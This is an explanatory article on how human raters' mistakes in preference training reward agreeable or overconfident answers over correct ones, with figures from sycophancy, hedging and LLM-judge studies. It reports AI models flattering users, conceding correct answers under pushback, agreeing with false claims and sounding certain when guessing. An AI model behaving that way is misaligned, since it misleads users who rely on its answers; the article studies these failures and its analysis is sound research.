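# Correct answers that human raters mark down, and what training on those ratings removes

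## How a wrong rating becomes a training signal

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, which gives it a broad command of language and facts but does not yet make it a good assistant. They then train it further, partly using people's opinions of its answers. These people, called *raters*, include paid annotators and users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a chatbot's reply. *Preference training* means training a model to produce answers that raters score highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

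Developers train models on people's opinions because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF describes preferences as what developers use when a task has no right answer, such as choosing between two poems. But raters also judge many answers that are plainly right or wrong, and they do not always pick the right one. A correct answer can lose because it contradicts the user, admits doubt, declines a harmful request, sounds strange or is too hard to check. If most raters make the same kind of mistake, training moves the model away from the correct answer, even though every step of the procedure works as designed.

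### Collecting the ratings

Raters usually compare two replies to the same message. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic did this. A crowdworker wrote a message to the model, read two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one, and then the conversation continued. Workers could mark how strongly they preferred their pick, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and treated all the others as equally strong.

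OpenAI asked contractors to rank four to nine answers to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, and to score each answer from 1 to 7 (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Chat products collect simpler feedback. Lambert's *Preference Data* lists thumbs up or down on a single reply, side-by-side replies from two versions of a model, and the public voting site Arena, where voters can declare a tie. Paid comparison work also continues. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that compares technology platforms' policies, mentions workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection".

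Whatever the rating format, developers usually reduce the results to records of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, known collectively as *preference data*. The records don't include the reason for the choice, so a vote for the more accurate answer looks the same as a vote for the friendlier one.

### From votes to a reward

A model in training produces far more answers than people could read, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to stand in for the raters. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward, which should be higher for answers that raters would prefer.

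The link between rewards and votes is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards a and b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert derives it by giving each answer a positive strength and making A's chance of winning its share of the two strengths combined. Writing each strength as e raised to the power of the reward turns that share into the formula above. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the result, because the difference stays the same. Equal rewards mean even odds, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 means 88%.

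For each recorded comparison, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the rater preferred. Developers train the reward model to minimize the average loss.

Suppose that A is correct, B is wrong, and A wins 40 of 100 comparisons. The average loss is smallest when the predicted chance of A winning equals the observed 40%. Turning the formula around gives

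a − b = ln(40/60) ≈ −0.41

The correct answer ends up with a reward about 0.41 below the other answer's, and the average loss is then 0.673. A reward model that put the correct answer ahead by 0.41 would have a higher loss, 0.754, and further training would push it towards the wrong order. If the split stays the same, more votes only make the estimate of this wrong ranking more precise. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.81 to just under zero with 100 votes, and from −0.45 to −0.37 with 10,000.

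Real datasets rarely have a hundred votes on one pair of answers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, released about 65,000 comparisons of summaries and usually collected a single vote for each. The 40–60 split is better read as a pattern across many pairs, such as a hundred different questions where one answer corrects the user and the other goes along with their mistake. A reward model is a language model with a different output layer, and it learns what the winning answers have in common. If the correcting answer wins 40 of the hundred comparisons, the reward model can learn to score corrections lower in general, including on questions that no rater saw.

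Reward models can predict raters' choices quite well. Bai and colleagues checked theirs against the formula and found that, when they trained it on helpfulness data alone, the gap in reward predicted very accurately how often raters would prefer the higher-scoring reply. They took this as grounds for trusting the reward during training, at least on text similar to the training data. But the check measured only how well the reward predicted raters' choices, and a model that predicts those choices accurately reproduces the raters' mistakes too.

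### Training the language model against the reward

In the last stage, the language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity that training maximises, in simplified form, is

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities for different texts have shifted, and β sets its weight. Stiennon and colleagues included it partly to keep the model from producing text unlike anything the reward model had seen in training. Rejection sampling is a simpler method that doesn't use reinforcement learning. The language model generates many answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and developers train the language model on the highest-scoring answers.

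Raters take no part in this stage. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels. Any mistakes the reward model had learned from the rankings also affected its scores on those prompts. The distance term limits how far the language model moves but does not correct its direction, and repeated optimisation can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour.

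### Two errors in one vote

A rating is a kind of test for good answers, and like a medical test it can fail in two ways.

| | Rater approves the answer | Rater rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct or appropriate** | Sound rating | False-negative rating error |
| **Answer is wrong or inappropriate** | False-positive rating error | Sound rating |

With thumbs or scores, the two errors can occur separately. A thumbs-down on a correct reply is a false negative, but it doesn't reward a wrong reply. In a paired comparison between a correct answer and a wrong one, a mistaken vote is both errors at once. The loss then raises the wrong answer's reward and lowers the correct answer's by the same amount.

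Lambert points out that the answer a rater chooses is often just better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. Being chosen is therefore weak evidence that an answer is true, even when the rater has made no mistake.

### Random and systematic error

If five raters judge the same pair independently and each has a 40% chance of choosing wrongly, the majority is wrong about 32% of the time. With 101 such raters, this falls to about 2%. But if each rater has a 60% chance of choosing wrongly, the majority is wrong about 68% of the time with five raters and about 98% of the time with 101.

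Errors of the 40% kind are *random*, meaning that they scatter and pooling ratings cancels them out. An error is *systematic* when most raters make it in the same direction, so adding raters makes the pooled verdict more likely to be wrong.

Most datasets will contain both questions that raters usually get right and questions they usually get wrong, and an average can hide the difference. Suppose each rater errs 20% of the time on ninety questions and 60% of the time on another ten. A single rater gets 24 wrong on average, and a majority of five gets 12 wrong. A developer who watches only the total would see errors halve. But the error rate on the ten hard questions has risen from 60% to 68%, and those ten now account for more than half of the remaining mistakes.

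When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority vote of three raters, agreement with the researchers' own choices rose from 72% to 77%. If the raters' errors had been independent and equally likely on every pair, agreement should have reached about 81%. Shared errors would explain the shortfall, but so would noise in the researchers' judgments, since on one set of comparisons the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises another possible cause of shared errors, which is that working conditions alter raters' judgments while they are labelling.

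Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between crowdworkers and researchers. These figures measure how often raters agree, not how often they are right. Low agreement suggests a noisy or difficult task, but high agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. If 95% of raters make the same mistake, two raters picked at random will still agree about 90% of the time.

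Reward models are robust to random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested this by making a growing share of the training labels random. With 25% random labels, the reward model still picked the better answer in 80% of cases on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, close to its result with clean labels. Accuracy was 72% with 75% random labels, and fell to 53%, roughly chance, only when every label was random. This is because random votes shrink a correct answer's lead but don't reverse it, as a systematic error does. If a correct answer would win 80 votes in 100 and coin flips replace half the votes, it still wins 65, and its lead in reward under the formula falls from 1.39 to 0.62.

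It is harder to establish how often real ratings lean one way. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined how consistently individual raters treated similar material in two public datasets. Some of the inconsistency looks like pure noise. For example, one rater gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 points out of 100 on three occasions. But in ratings of how harmful a prompt was, the less consistent raters were also more lenient, by about 13 points out of 100, and removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This is good evidence that the noise does not simply average out, but weaker evidence about who was right, because the comparison included no independent verdict on harm and a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

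### Why raters choose the wrong answer

Sometimes the rater cannot tell which answer is right. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred replies with broken web links, even though a broken link is one of the easiest falsehoods to catch. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferring a fluent wrong answer to a correct one as a common error in preference data.

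In other cases the rater can tell that an answer is right but dislikes it anyway, perhaps because it is unwelcome or shows that the rater was mistaken. The usual set-up makes this more likely, because the person who wrote the message often also judges the replies. Lambert mentions that practitioners have not settled whether someone else should judge them, to avoid rewarding *sycophancy*, meaning agreement or flattery when the user needed correction or frankness.

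Sometimes a rater reports which answer they prefer when what matters is which one is true, and even a careful rater can honestly prefer the less accurate answer. Stiennon and colleagues chose an example to show this conflict, in which raters compared two summaries of a long post by a woman anxious about planning her wedding. One summary covered more of her worries but said, inaccurately, that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was entirely accurate but missed most of the post. The inaccurate summary won by four votes to three. Those four raters may well have been right that it was more useful, but their votes still rewarded a false statement.

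Instructions to raters can create the same mismatch on a larger scale. While collecting training data for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, explaining that these were what they really cared about. So a vote for a helpful but slightly untrue answer could follow the instructions for training data but violate those for the final evaluation.

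The vote does not show which of these causes produced it, and the causes need different remedies. More time or better tools may help a rater who cannot tell whether an answer is correct, but will do little for one who already knows it is correct and resents it.

### What it takes to call a rating wrong

Showing that a rating is wrong requires a verdict that does not come from the raters. An *answer key* is a set of such verdicts, which software tests, mathematical proofs or experts with enough time can supply. Without an answer key, a rating can't be called wrong just because most raters disagree with it, since the minority may be right.

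Questions of fact, such as the boiling point of a liquid, can usually have an answer key because the answer does not depend on who is asking, though a key is sometimes expensive to produce. Refusals and advice are harder to rate because people can disagree about them without anyone being mistaken. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each can apply a consistent standard and still disagree with the others. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked raters whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much guesswork about how somebody would use the answer. They switched to narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content.

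*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, gives an idea of how much raters differ. In it, 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 replies, with about five assessments per reply. Agreement between one worker and the average of the others was 0.32, where 1 would be perfect. OpenAI's model o3 agreed more closely with the workers' average, at 0.58. The researchers did not treat the workers as a source of ground truth, so neither number measures how well the workers or o3 judged.

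For refusals and advice, we can still write down a standard first, such as a rule about which requests a model should decline or a panel of doctors' judgment of what a patient needs to hear, and call a rating wrong by that standard. But someone who rejects the standard will also reject the verdict, a problem that doesn't arise with a question about boiling points.

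## Corrections of a user's factual mistake

If a user tells a chatbot that the sun looks yellow from space and asks for its thoughts, a correct reply has to contradict the user. A rater who shares the user's belief or dislikes the contradiction will prefer a reply that agrees.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the founding study of this problem, first tested how five assistants of the time behaved. When a user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Users who tentatively suggested a wrong answer reduced a model's accuracy by up to 27%. Assistants that could name the author of a famous poem often went along with a user who named somebody else. One analysed John Donne's "Song" as a work by Sylvia Plath.

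Such behaviour doesn't show that raters are to blame, because we can only learn what they reward from their ratings. Sharma and colleagues found some sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning had started, which suggests that earlier training stages contribute too. A model may also accept any claim in its prompt, whoever makes it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes an experiment to separate these possibilities in four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers add a statement supporting a wrong option to a multiple-choice question, attribute it to the user or to another source, and vary whether the user will see the answer. If the source makes no difference, at least part of what looks like deference to users is a general tendency to accept whatever the prompt contains.

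### What 15,000 comparisons rewarded

Sharma and colleagues used HH-RLHF, the public dataset of crowdworkers' choices from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They drew 15,000 pairs of replies at random from its helpfulness portion and had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, funnier, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A feature scored +1 if reply A had more of it, −1 if reply B did, and 0 if they were level. The researchers then fitted this formula to the crowdworkers' choices:

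P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Each φ is a feature's score and each α is that feature's fitted weight. The formula is the same logistic one that links rewards to votes, except that the difference in reward is now made up of 23 readable parts. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on comparisons held back from the fitting, while a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%.

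No single feature mattered much. A reply that was ahead on one feature and level on the rest would win at most about 56% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of a win, though an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor in some re-runs. Truthfulness also raised a reply's chances of winning.

I would not read too much into the exact ranking: -> 

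the figure for matching the user adds together two features, beliefs the user stated and beliefs the user implied, because their separate weights were unreliable. That gives it an advantage over features that count singly. GPT-4 also judged which reply was more truthful, without an answer key.

A more serious limit is that the regression formula has one weight for agreement, whether or not the user is right. The regression is good evidence that agreement helped a reply on average, but it doesn't show whether raters marked down corrections that users needed.

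### The test on 266 misconceptions

To test that directly, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions. About half came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular falsehoods, and from a podcast that debunks health fads. GPT-4 suggested the others, and one of the researchers checked them. In each prompt the user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers prepared three kinds of reply:

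- a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right."
- an explained correction, a paragraph on why the claim is false
- an agreeing answer, a persuasive paragraph in support of the claim

They asked Claude 2 how likely each misconception was to be true, then sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, with those rated more likely to be true counted as harder.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored explained corrections above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest level the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

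Human raters saw only the explained correction and the agreeing answer. Five crowdworkers judged each pair, for a total of 1,330 judgments. The researchers asked them which reply was better and told them not to look anything up. The workers tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the difficulty rose. Sharma and colleagues plot this trend but give no percentages in the text. No human rater compared an agreeing answer with a bare correction, so the 95% figure applies only to a reward model.

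The comparison also favored the agreeing answers. To produce them, Sharma and colleagues told a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 attempts per misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They describe no such selection for the explained corrections. The bare corrections gave no reasons, so a preference for the agreeing answers over them may partly be a preference for answers that include an explanation. The test suits its purpose, which was to measure how well corrections compete with highly persuasive false answers. It doesn't estimate how often raters reject corrections in ordinary data, where the competing reply is rarely the best of thousands.

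The test was probably too easy on raters in one respect, because the workers were judging a correction of somebody else's mistake and had no pride at stake. When they chose wrongly, the most likely reason is that they couldn't tell which paragraph was true. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about raters who resent a correction they know is right, and real users who vote on their own conversations might do worse.

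The results on the hardest items need particular care. A claim reached the top level because Claude 2 rated it relatively likely to be true, so the level also includes some defensible claims. Two examples are that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease and that people eat worse than they used to because of processed food. A nutritionist might accept either with qualifications. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the claims they treat as misconceptions may be true. If a claim is true, a rater who preferred the answer that agreed with it made no mistake.

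### Agreement with users who are right

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), takes up the question that the regression left open. It defines sycophancy as unwarranted agreement, so agreeing with a correct claim doesn't count.

Their grader, a language model, first sorted each of the user's claims into one of seven categories, including valid, invalid and contested. It then rated each reply's agreeability on a seven-point scale, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. The researchers applied the grader to three datasets: HH-RLHF, votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment. Zhang, Milli and colleagues built Community Alignment in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) to capture how preferences differ within and between five countries.

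For each dataset, they calculated a gap, which is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. In HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The two replies were equally agreeable in the remaining 39.6%.

| Gap in percentage points | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
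|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid claims about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Invalid claims from users open to correction | +6.7 | −3.5 | +4.1 |

In HH-RLHF, raters favoured agreement more strongly on valid factual claims than on either group of invalid claims in the table. The earlier regression used the same dataset, so part of the reward for matching the user's beliefs was probably a reward for agreeing with people who were right. A model trained on these votes could still learn to agree more in general, including with people who are wrong.

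The Chatbot Arena results are less reassuring. Their largest gap in the table, 23.4 points, is for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as an unfair description of a quarrel. But when users with invalid claims seemed open to correction, voters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. For valid claims, the gap was also larger when the user seemed closed to disagreement (21.8 points) than when the user seemed open to it (13.4 points).

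None of these rows isolates false factual claims, which Sharma and colleagues tested. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report a separate figure for those only among American raters in Community Alignment, and it goes against the general pattern. The gap was 10.1 points on false factual claims and 3.4 on true ones. The estimate for false claims comes from 375 pairs, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 17 points if the pairs were independent. They aren't, because raters chose among four replies and each choice produced three pairs. The estimate therefore rests on only about 125 choices, and the true gap could be close to zero.

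### Who rated, and what they were shown

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ partly because their raters had different roles. The HH-RLHF workers acted as users seeking help. Roughly 20 of them supplied about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues decided which workers to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and did not check whether their choices were accurate. The habits of a few people could therefore account for much of that dataset's gap.

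Chatbot Arena's voters are users asking their own questions. A voter who has just described a quarrel is a party to it, which might explain why voters favored agreement so strongly on moral claims. But the two replies usually come from different models, so a vote also reflects the models' other differences.

Community Alignment used 3,603 paid raters in five countries. Many of its conversations opened with a prompt written in advance, so the rater had no mistaken belief of their own to defend at the start. Raters wrote their own messages after that. The researchers told the model that wrote the opening prompts to avoid physical health, politics and misinformation, subjects on which people strongly hold false beliefs.

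The instructions are a less convincing explanation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose that Community Alignment's raters may have judged in a more "value-sensitive frame". Zhang and colleagues told those raters to rely only on their own opinions and personal preferences, in instructions that didn't mention accuracy. The HH-RLHF workers had instructions to reward honesty, but their gap was seven times as large. If instructions were the main cause, we would expect Community Alignment to have the larger gap.

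The replies themselves may matter more. In Community Alignment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote all four candidates, and most came from a prompt asking for replies that "represent diverse values". Such replies can differ in outlook but agree with the user equally, and 69.8% of pairs were equally agreeable, compared with 51.8% in Chatbot Arena. These ties automatically shrink the gap, but they don't account for all of the difference. Among the other pairs, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one 52% of the time in Community Alignment and 59% in each of the other two datasets.

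Raters, topics, instructions and replies all differed across the datasets, so comparing them can't show which of these caused the difference. An experiment could isolate the cause by showing the same two replies to people who hold the false belief and to people who don't.

### How recent models correct false claims

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 recent models 3,298 messages written to elicit unwarranted agreement. Claude 4.6 Opus wrongly agreed with about 0.2% of them and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with about 48%. On average, the models wrongly agreed with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of those from users who seemed open to it.

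Readers may not notice the correction in a reply that is counted as one. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines how seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, word their corrections in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The researchers turned wrong options from an academic multiple-choice test into false statements. Sometimes they asked a model directly whether a statement was true. In other prompts, a student preparing for an exam asked for search terms related to the statement, or a professor asked for relevant papers.

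When the user was seeking information, the models challenged the user's statement in 65.3% of replies. Most of the models challenged the same statements more often when asked about them directly, so missing knowledge doesn't explain all of the replies that didn't challenge the user. They also challenged a statement less often when the user attributed it to a textbook rather than a friend.

The corrections were often weak. Typically, fewer than half of the replies that pushed back said outright that the claim was false. Others, for example, called it an oversimplification or offered a better formulation. Of all the information-seeking replies, 29.4% mixed pushback with praise or confirmation, and the share was 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The replies averaged about 47 lines, of which two or three contained the pushback.

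The researchers then tested whether the models' replies corrected readers' beliefs. They had 300 English, German and Chinese speakers rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading the replies. Among the English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably moved beliefs in the right direction. Even after explicit refutation, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, compared with 28.7% after purely indirect pushback. Among the Chinese speakers, only affirmation followed by indirect pushback had a significant effect. The researchers had no ready explanation for this difference, and the Chinese group was also more educated.

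Nobody in this experiment chose between replies, so it can't show that people prefer soft corrections or that preference training made corrections soft. It does show a problem with collecting votes, which is that raters can't reward a correction they overlook. If a reply opens with praise and buries its objection, raters may vote for it because they think it agrees with the user, while a grader records it as a correction.

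### How heavily raters penalise correction

If raters disliked correction as such, a reply that challenged the user would lose about as often when the user was wrong as when the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data allow a rough check, because their grader also flagged replies that agreed when they shouldn't have and replies that challenged a user who was right. For pairs in which exactly one reply had a given flag, the table shows how often the less accommodating reply lost.

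| The less accommodating reply lost | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the other reply wrongly agreed with the user | 58% | 55% | 50% |
| When it wrongly challenged the user | 59% | 74% | 61% |

Raters in Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment penalized unwarranted challenges to the user considerably more than warranted ones, so a dislike of correction alone doesn't explain their ratings. The HH-RLHF workers treated the two almost alike. They may have disliked being challenged, or they may have been unable to tell when a challenge was justified because they didn't check the facts.

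These percentages cover moral and personal claims as well as factual ones, and they don't adjust for other differences between the replies, such as length. The grader also makes errors. On 299 test replies, it matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time, and in all 24 errors it flagged a reply for wrongful agreement when the majority had not. On the preference data, it and two other language models agreed only moderately about which replies to flag. Random flagging errors pull the percentages towards 50, so the real penalty may be larger than the table suggests.

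The best estimate is therefore a modest penalty on corrections that users need, though it appears in only two of the three datasets. Under the reward formula, if corrections lose 58% of comparisons, the reply that wrongly agrees has a reward about 0.32 higher. The penalty can be much larger when the correction gives no reasons or the agreeing answer is unusually persuasive, but the evidence for that comes mainly from a reward model tested on answers designed to deceive.

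## Answers that admit uncertainty

If someone asks for the capital of Mauritania, "It's Nouakchott" and "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" give the same correct answer. The second contains a *hedge*, wording that signals doubt. Hedges help users when a model is sometimes wrong, because they show which answers to check. For that to work, the model has to be *calibrated*, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. If raters mark hedges down wherever they appear, training teaches the model to sound just as sure when it is guessing.

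Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a penalty on answers that admit uncertainty in human choices, in a reward model trained on those choices, and in finished language models. They found one in all three, but it was small in the human choices.

### Hedges in the human data

Zhou and colleagues examined four datasets behind an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. These were OpenAI's comparisons of answers to questions, its comparisons of summaries, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise. The last dataset's name suggests that some of its choices did not come from people. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, so about 47% of the texts with a hedge were chosen.

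Raters preferred plain statements, with no comment on their reliability, to both hedged statements and statements of certainty. In direct comparisons, they chose plain text 9% more often than text that stated certainty. They chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text that stated certainty. Expressions such as "I'm 100% certain" appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that an authoritative tone helped replies in HH-RLHF, since a plain statement can sound authoritative without expressing certainty.

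The penalty for hedging is small. If "9% less often" means that hedged text wins about 45.5% of comparisons and plain text 54.5%, the reward formula scores hedged text 0.18 lower, a little over half the gap estimated above for corrections that users need. Zhou and colleagues also did not check whether the answers in these datasets were right, so a hedge on a wild guess counts the same as a hedge on a well-known fact.

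Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found a larger penalty with a method that doesn't need a list of phrases. They trained a small neural network to find the ways paired replies most often differ, and had a language model describe each difference in words. They then estimated how each difference affected the vote, holding length constant. In HH-RLHF, replies that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question had a win rate 14 points lower. Part of that penalty is probably for not answering, which is a worse fault than expressing uncertainty about an answer.

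Raters in other datasets had different preferences. In a dataset built from Reddit, a definitive, unqualified answer gained 8 points. In PRISM, where raters discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion with various models, a reply that asserted a definitive opinion lost 8 points, though one in which the model declined to give an opinion lost 14. Raters seem to accept some reserve on open questions. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers before the analysis, so their figures offer little evidence of how raters treat doubt about a fact.

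### Hedges in the models

Zhou and colleagues tested the OpenAssistant reward model on questions of the form "What is the capital of X?", each followed by only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the usual reward formula, the 5.88-point gap between plain and hedged openings would mean that the plain one is preferred more than 99% of the time. The choices in the training data were far less one-sided.

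The reward model may well have exaggerated the raters' preference, and this test can't show by how much, so the order of the scores is more trustworthy than their size. The openings had no answer attached, and a reward model trained on whole replies has little basis for scoring one that stops after three words. Many of the hedges were also heavy, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, maybe it's", and could be mistaken for the start of a refusal.

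Zhou and colleagues then compared language models before and after RLHF. The base version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and a version trained on example answers both used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the version trained with RLHF used more expressions of certainty. Meta's Llama 2 family showed a similar reversal, although its smallest chat model still used more hedges.

RLHF models lean towards stated certainty even though raters don't reward it, probably because most of the prompts asked the model to express its confidence. This discouraged the plain statements that raters like best and left a choice between doubt and certainty. Between those two, the human data slightly favour certainty and the reward model strongly favours it.

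The three results don't form a single causal chain, because the four datasets trained OpenAssistant's reward model, while OpenAI and Meta used their own. Phrase counts also show only a change in tone, but other studies have measured the loss of calibration directly.

### Why plain statements matter

When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models multiple-choice questions without asking about confidence, about 95% of the answers expressed neither uncertainty nor certainty. Whether this is a problem depends on how people interpret such answers.

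The researchers recruited 25 people for a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries. Each participant saw 106 questions, each with the opening of a reply from an imaginary AI agent called Marvin, and chose either to rely on Marvin or to look the answer up later. Because the replies broke off before naming a city, participants could judge only the wording. They relied on expressions of certainty 89% of the time and on plain statements 86% of the time, but on hedges less than 10% of the time. More participants relied on milder wording, with 64% accepting "I believe it's" and 4% accepting "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

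People treat a plain statement almost as a claim of certainty, so training can make answers overconfident just by removing their hedges, even if raters don't reward explicit claims of confidence. For example, if a model has an even chance of being right about a country's capital, roughly one reader in ten will rely on a heavily hedged answer, while nearly nine in ten will rely on one that simply names the city.

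Overconfidence can also do lasting damage to trust in a model's wording. In a longer version of the game, people played 50 rounds, saw the whole answer and learned after each round whether Marvin had been right. For one group, Marvin stated certainty only when it was right and hedged only when it was wrong, and these players made the right decision in 97% of rounds. For another group, Marvin confidently gave five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. These players decided correctly in 76% of those rounds and in only 86% of the remaining 30, even though Marvin's wording was accurate again. Each group had only 25 people, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to screen out careless ones, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

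### Errors that assertive wording hides

A confident tone also affects which mistakes raters notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five models summarise news, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Some hidden instructions told a model to respond either cautiously, as if it didn't know the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. Others made the language simpler or more complex. The study covered 1,500 outputs.

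One group of crowdworkers scored the outputs from 1 to 5 for overall quality. A second group marked errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves, to estimate the true error rates.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, according to raters | Factual errors, according to researchers | Average quality score |
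|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 2.95 |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 3.75 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 3.84 |

Of the three kinds of answer, the researchers found the most factual errors in the assertive ones and the fewest in the cautious ones. The raters found the reverse, and they flagged errors in the assertive answers at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate.

The result for assertive answers is stronger than the one for cautious answers. If the 300 examples were spread evenly over the five kinds of instruction, each kind had about 60, so the 12.5% figure for cautious answers rests on fewer than ten answers with an error. Cautious answers may not have been more accurate than ordinary ones. Hosking and colleagues suggest that they contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. But the gap between raters and researchers was about 22 points for assertive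 answers and 5 for cautious ones, a difference too large for a few answers to explain.

The quality scores show the same pattern as the preference data. Adding assertiveness raised the average by only 0.09, while adding caution lowered it by 0.80. Not all of that drop is rating error, because the cautious instruction led to some answers that deserved low scores. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model under that instruction claimed not to know much about it and explained how to make regular gin instead. Without the instruction, the same model gave a recipe. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and Hosking and colleagues had to exclude refusals before comparing the error rates.

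### Do language models judge hedges better?

Developers often replace human raters with an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores or compares answers. If a judge assessed only content, hedges would not affect its verdict on whether an answer is correct.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a test of whether hedging or expressing certainty changes how LLM judges grade an answer. It used GPT-4o to add these expressions to answers that people had already marked as correct or incorrect, without changing the facts. In the first part of the test, the judge also saw a reference answer. Adding hedges to correct answers from GPT-4 cut the share that Llama 3 8B accepted from 95.0% to 47.8%, and the share that GPT-4o accepted from 92.7% to 73.7%. The share that GPT-4 Turbo accepted rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%. The rejections are clear false negatives,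 because the judges had only to decide whether the answer was correct and could see the reference.

Hedges also changed which of two models was rated higher. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers only, it won 22.8%, and more than 30% of the judgments switched to the weaker model.

That switch is harder to call an error, because the judge had no reference answer in this comparison, and a hedge is then some evidence that an answer is wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, models that hedged were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for models that claimed certainty. A judge without better information can reasonably take "I'm not sure" into account. But the EMBER researchers had added the hedges artificially, so that reasoning misled the judge about these answers.

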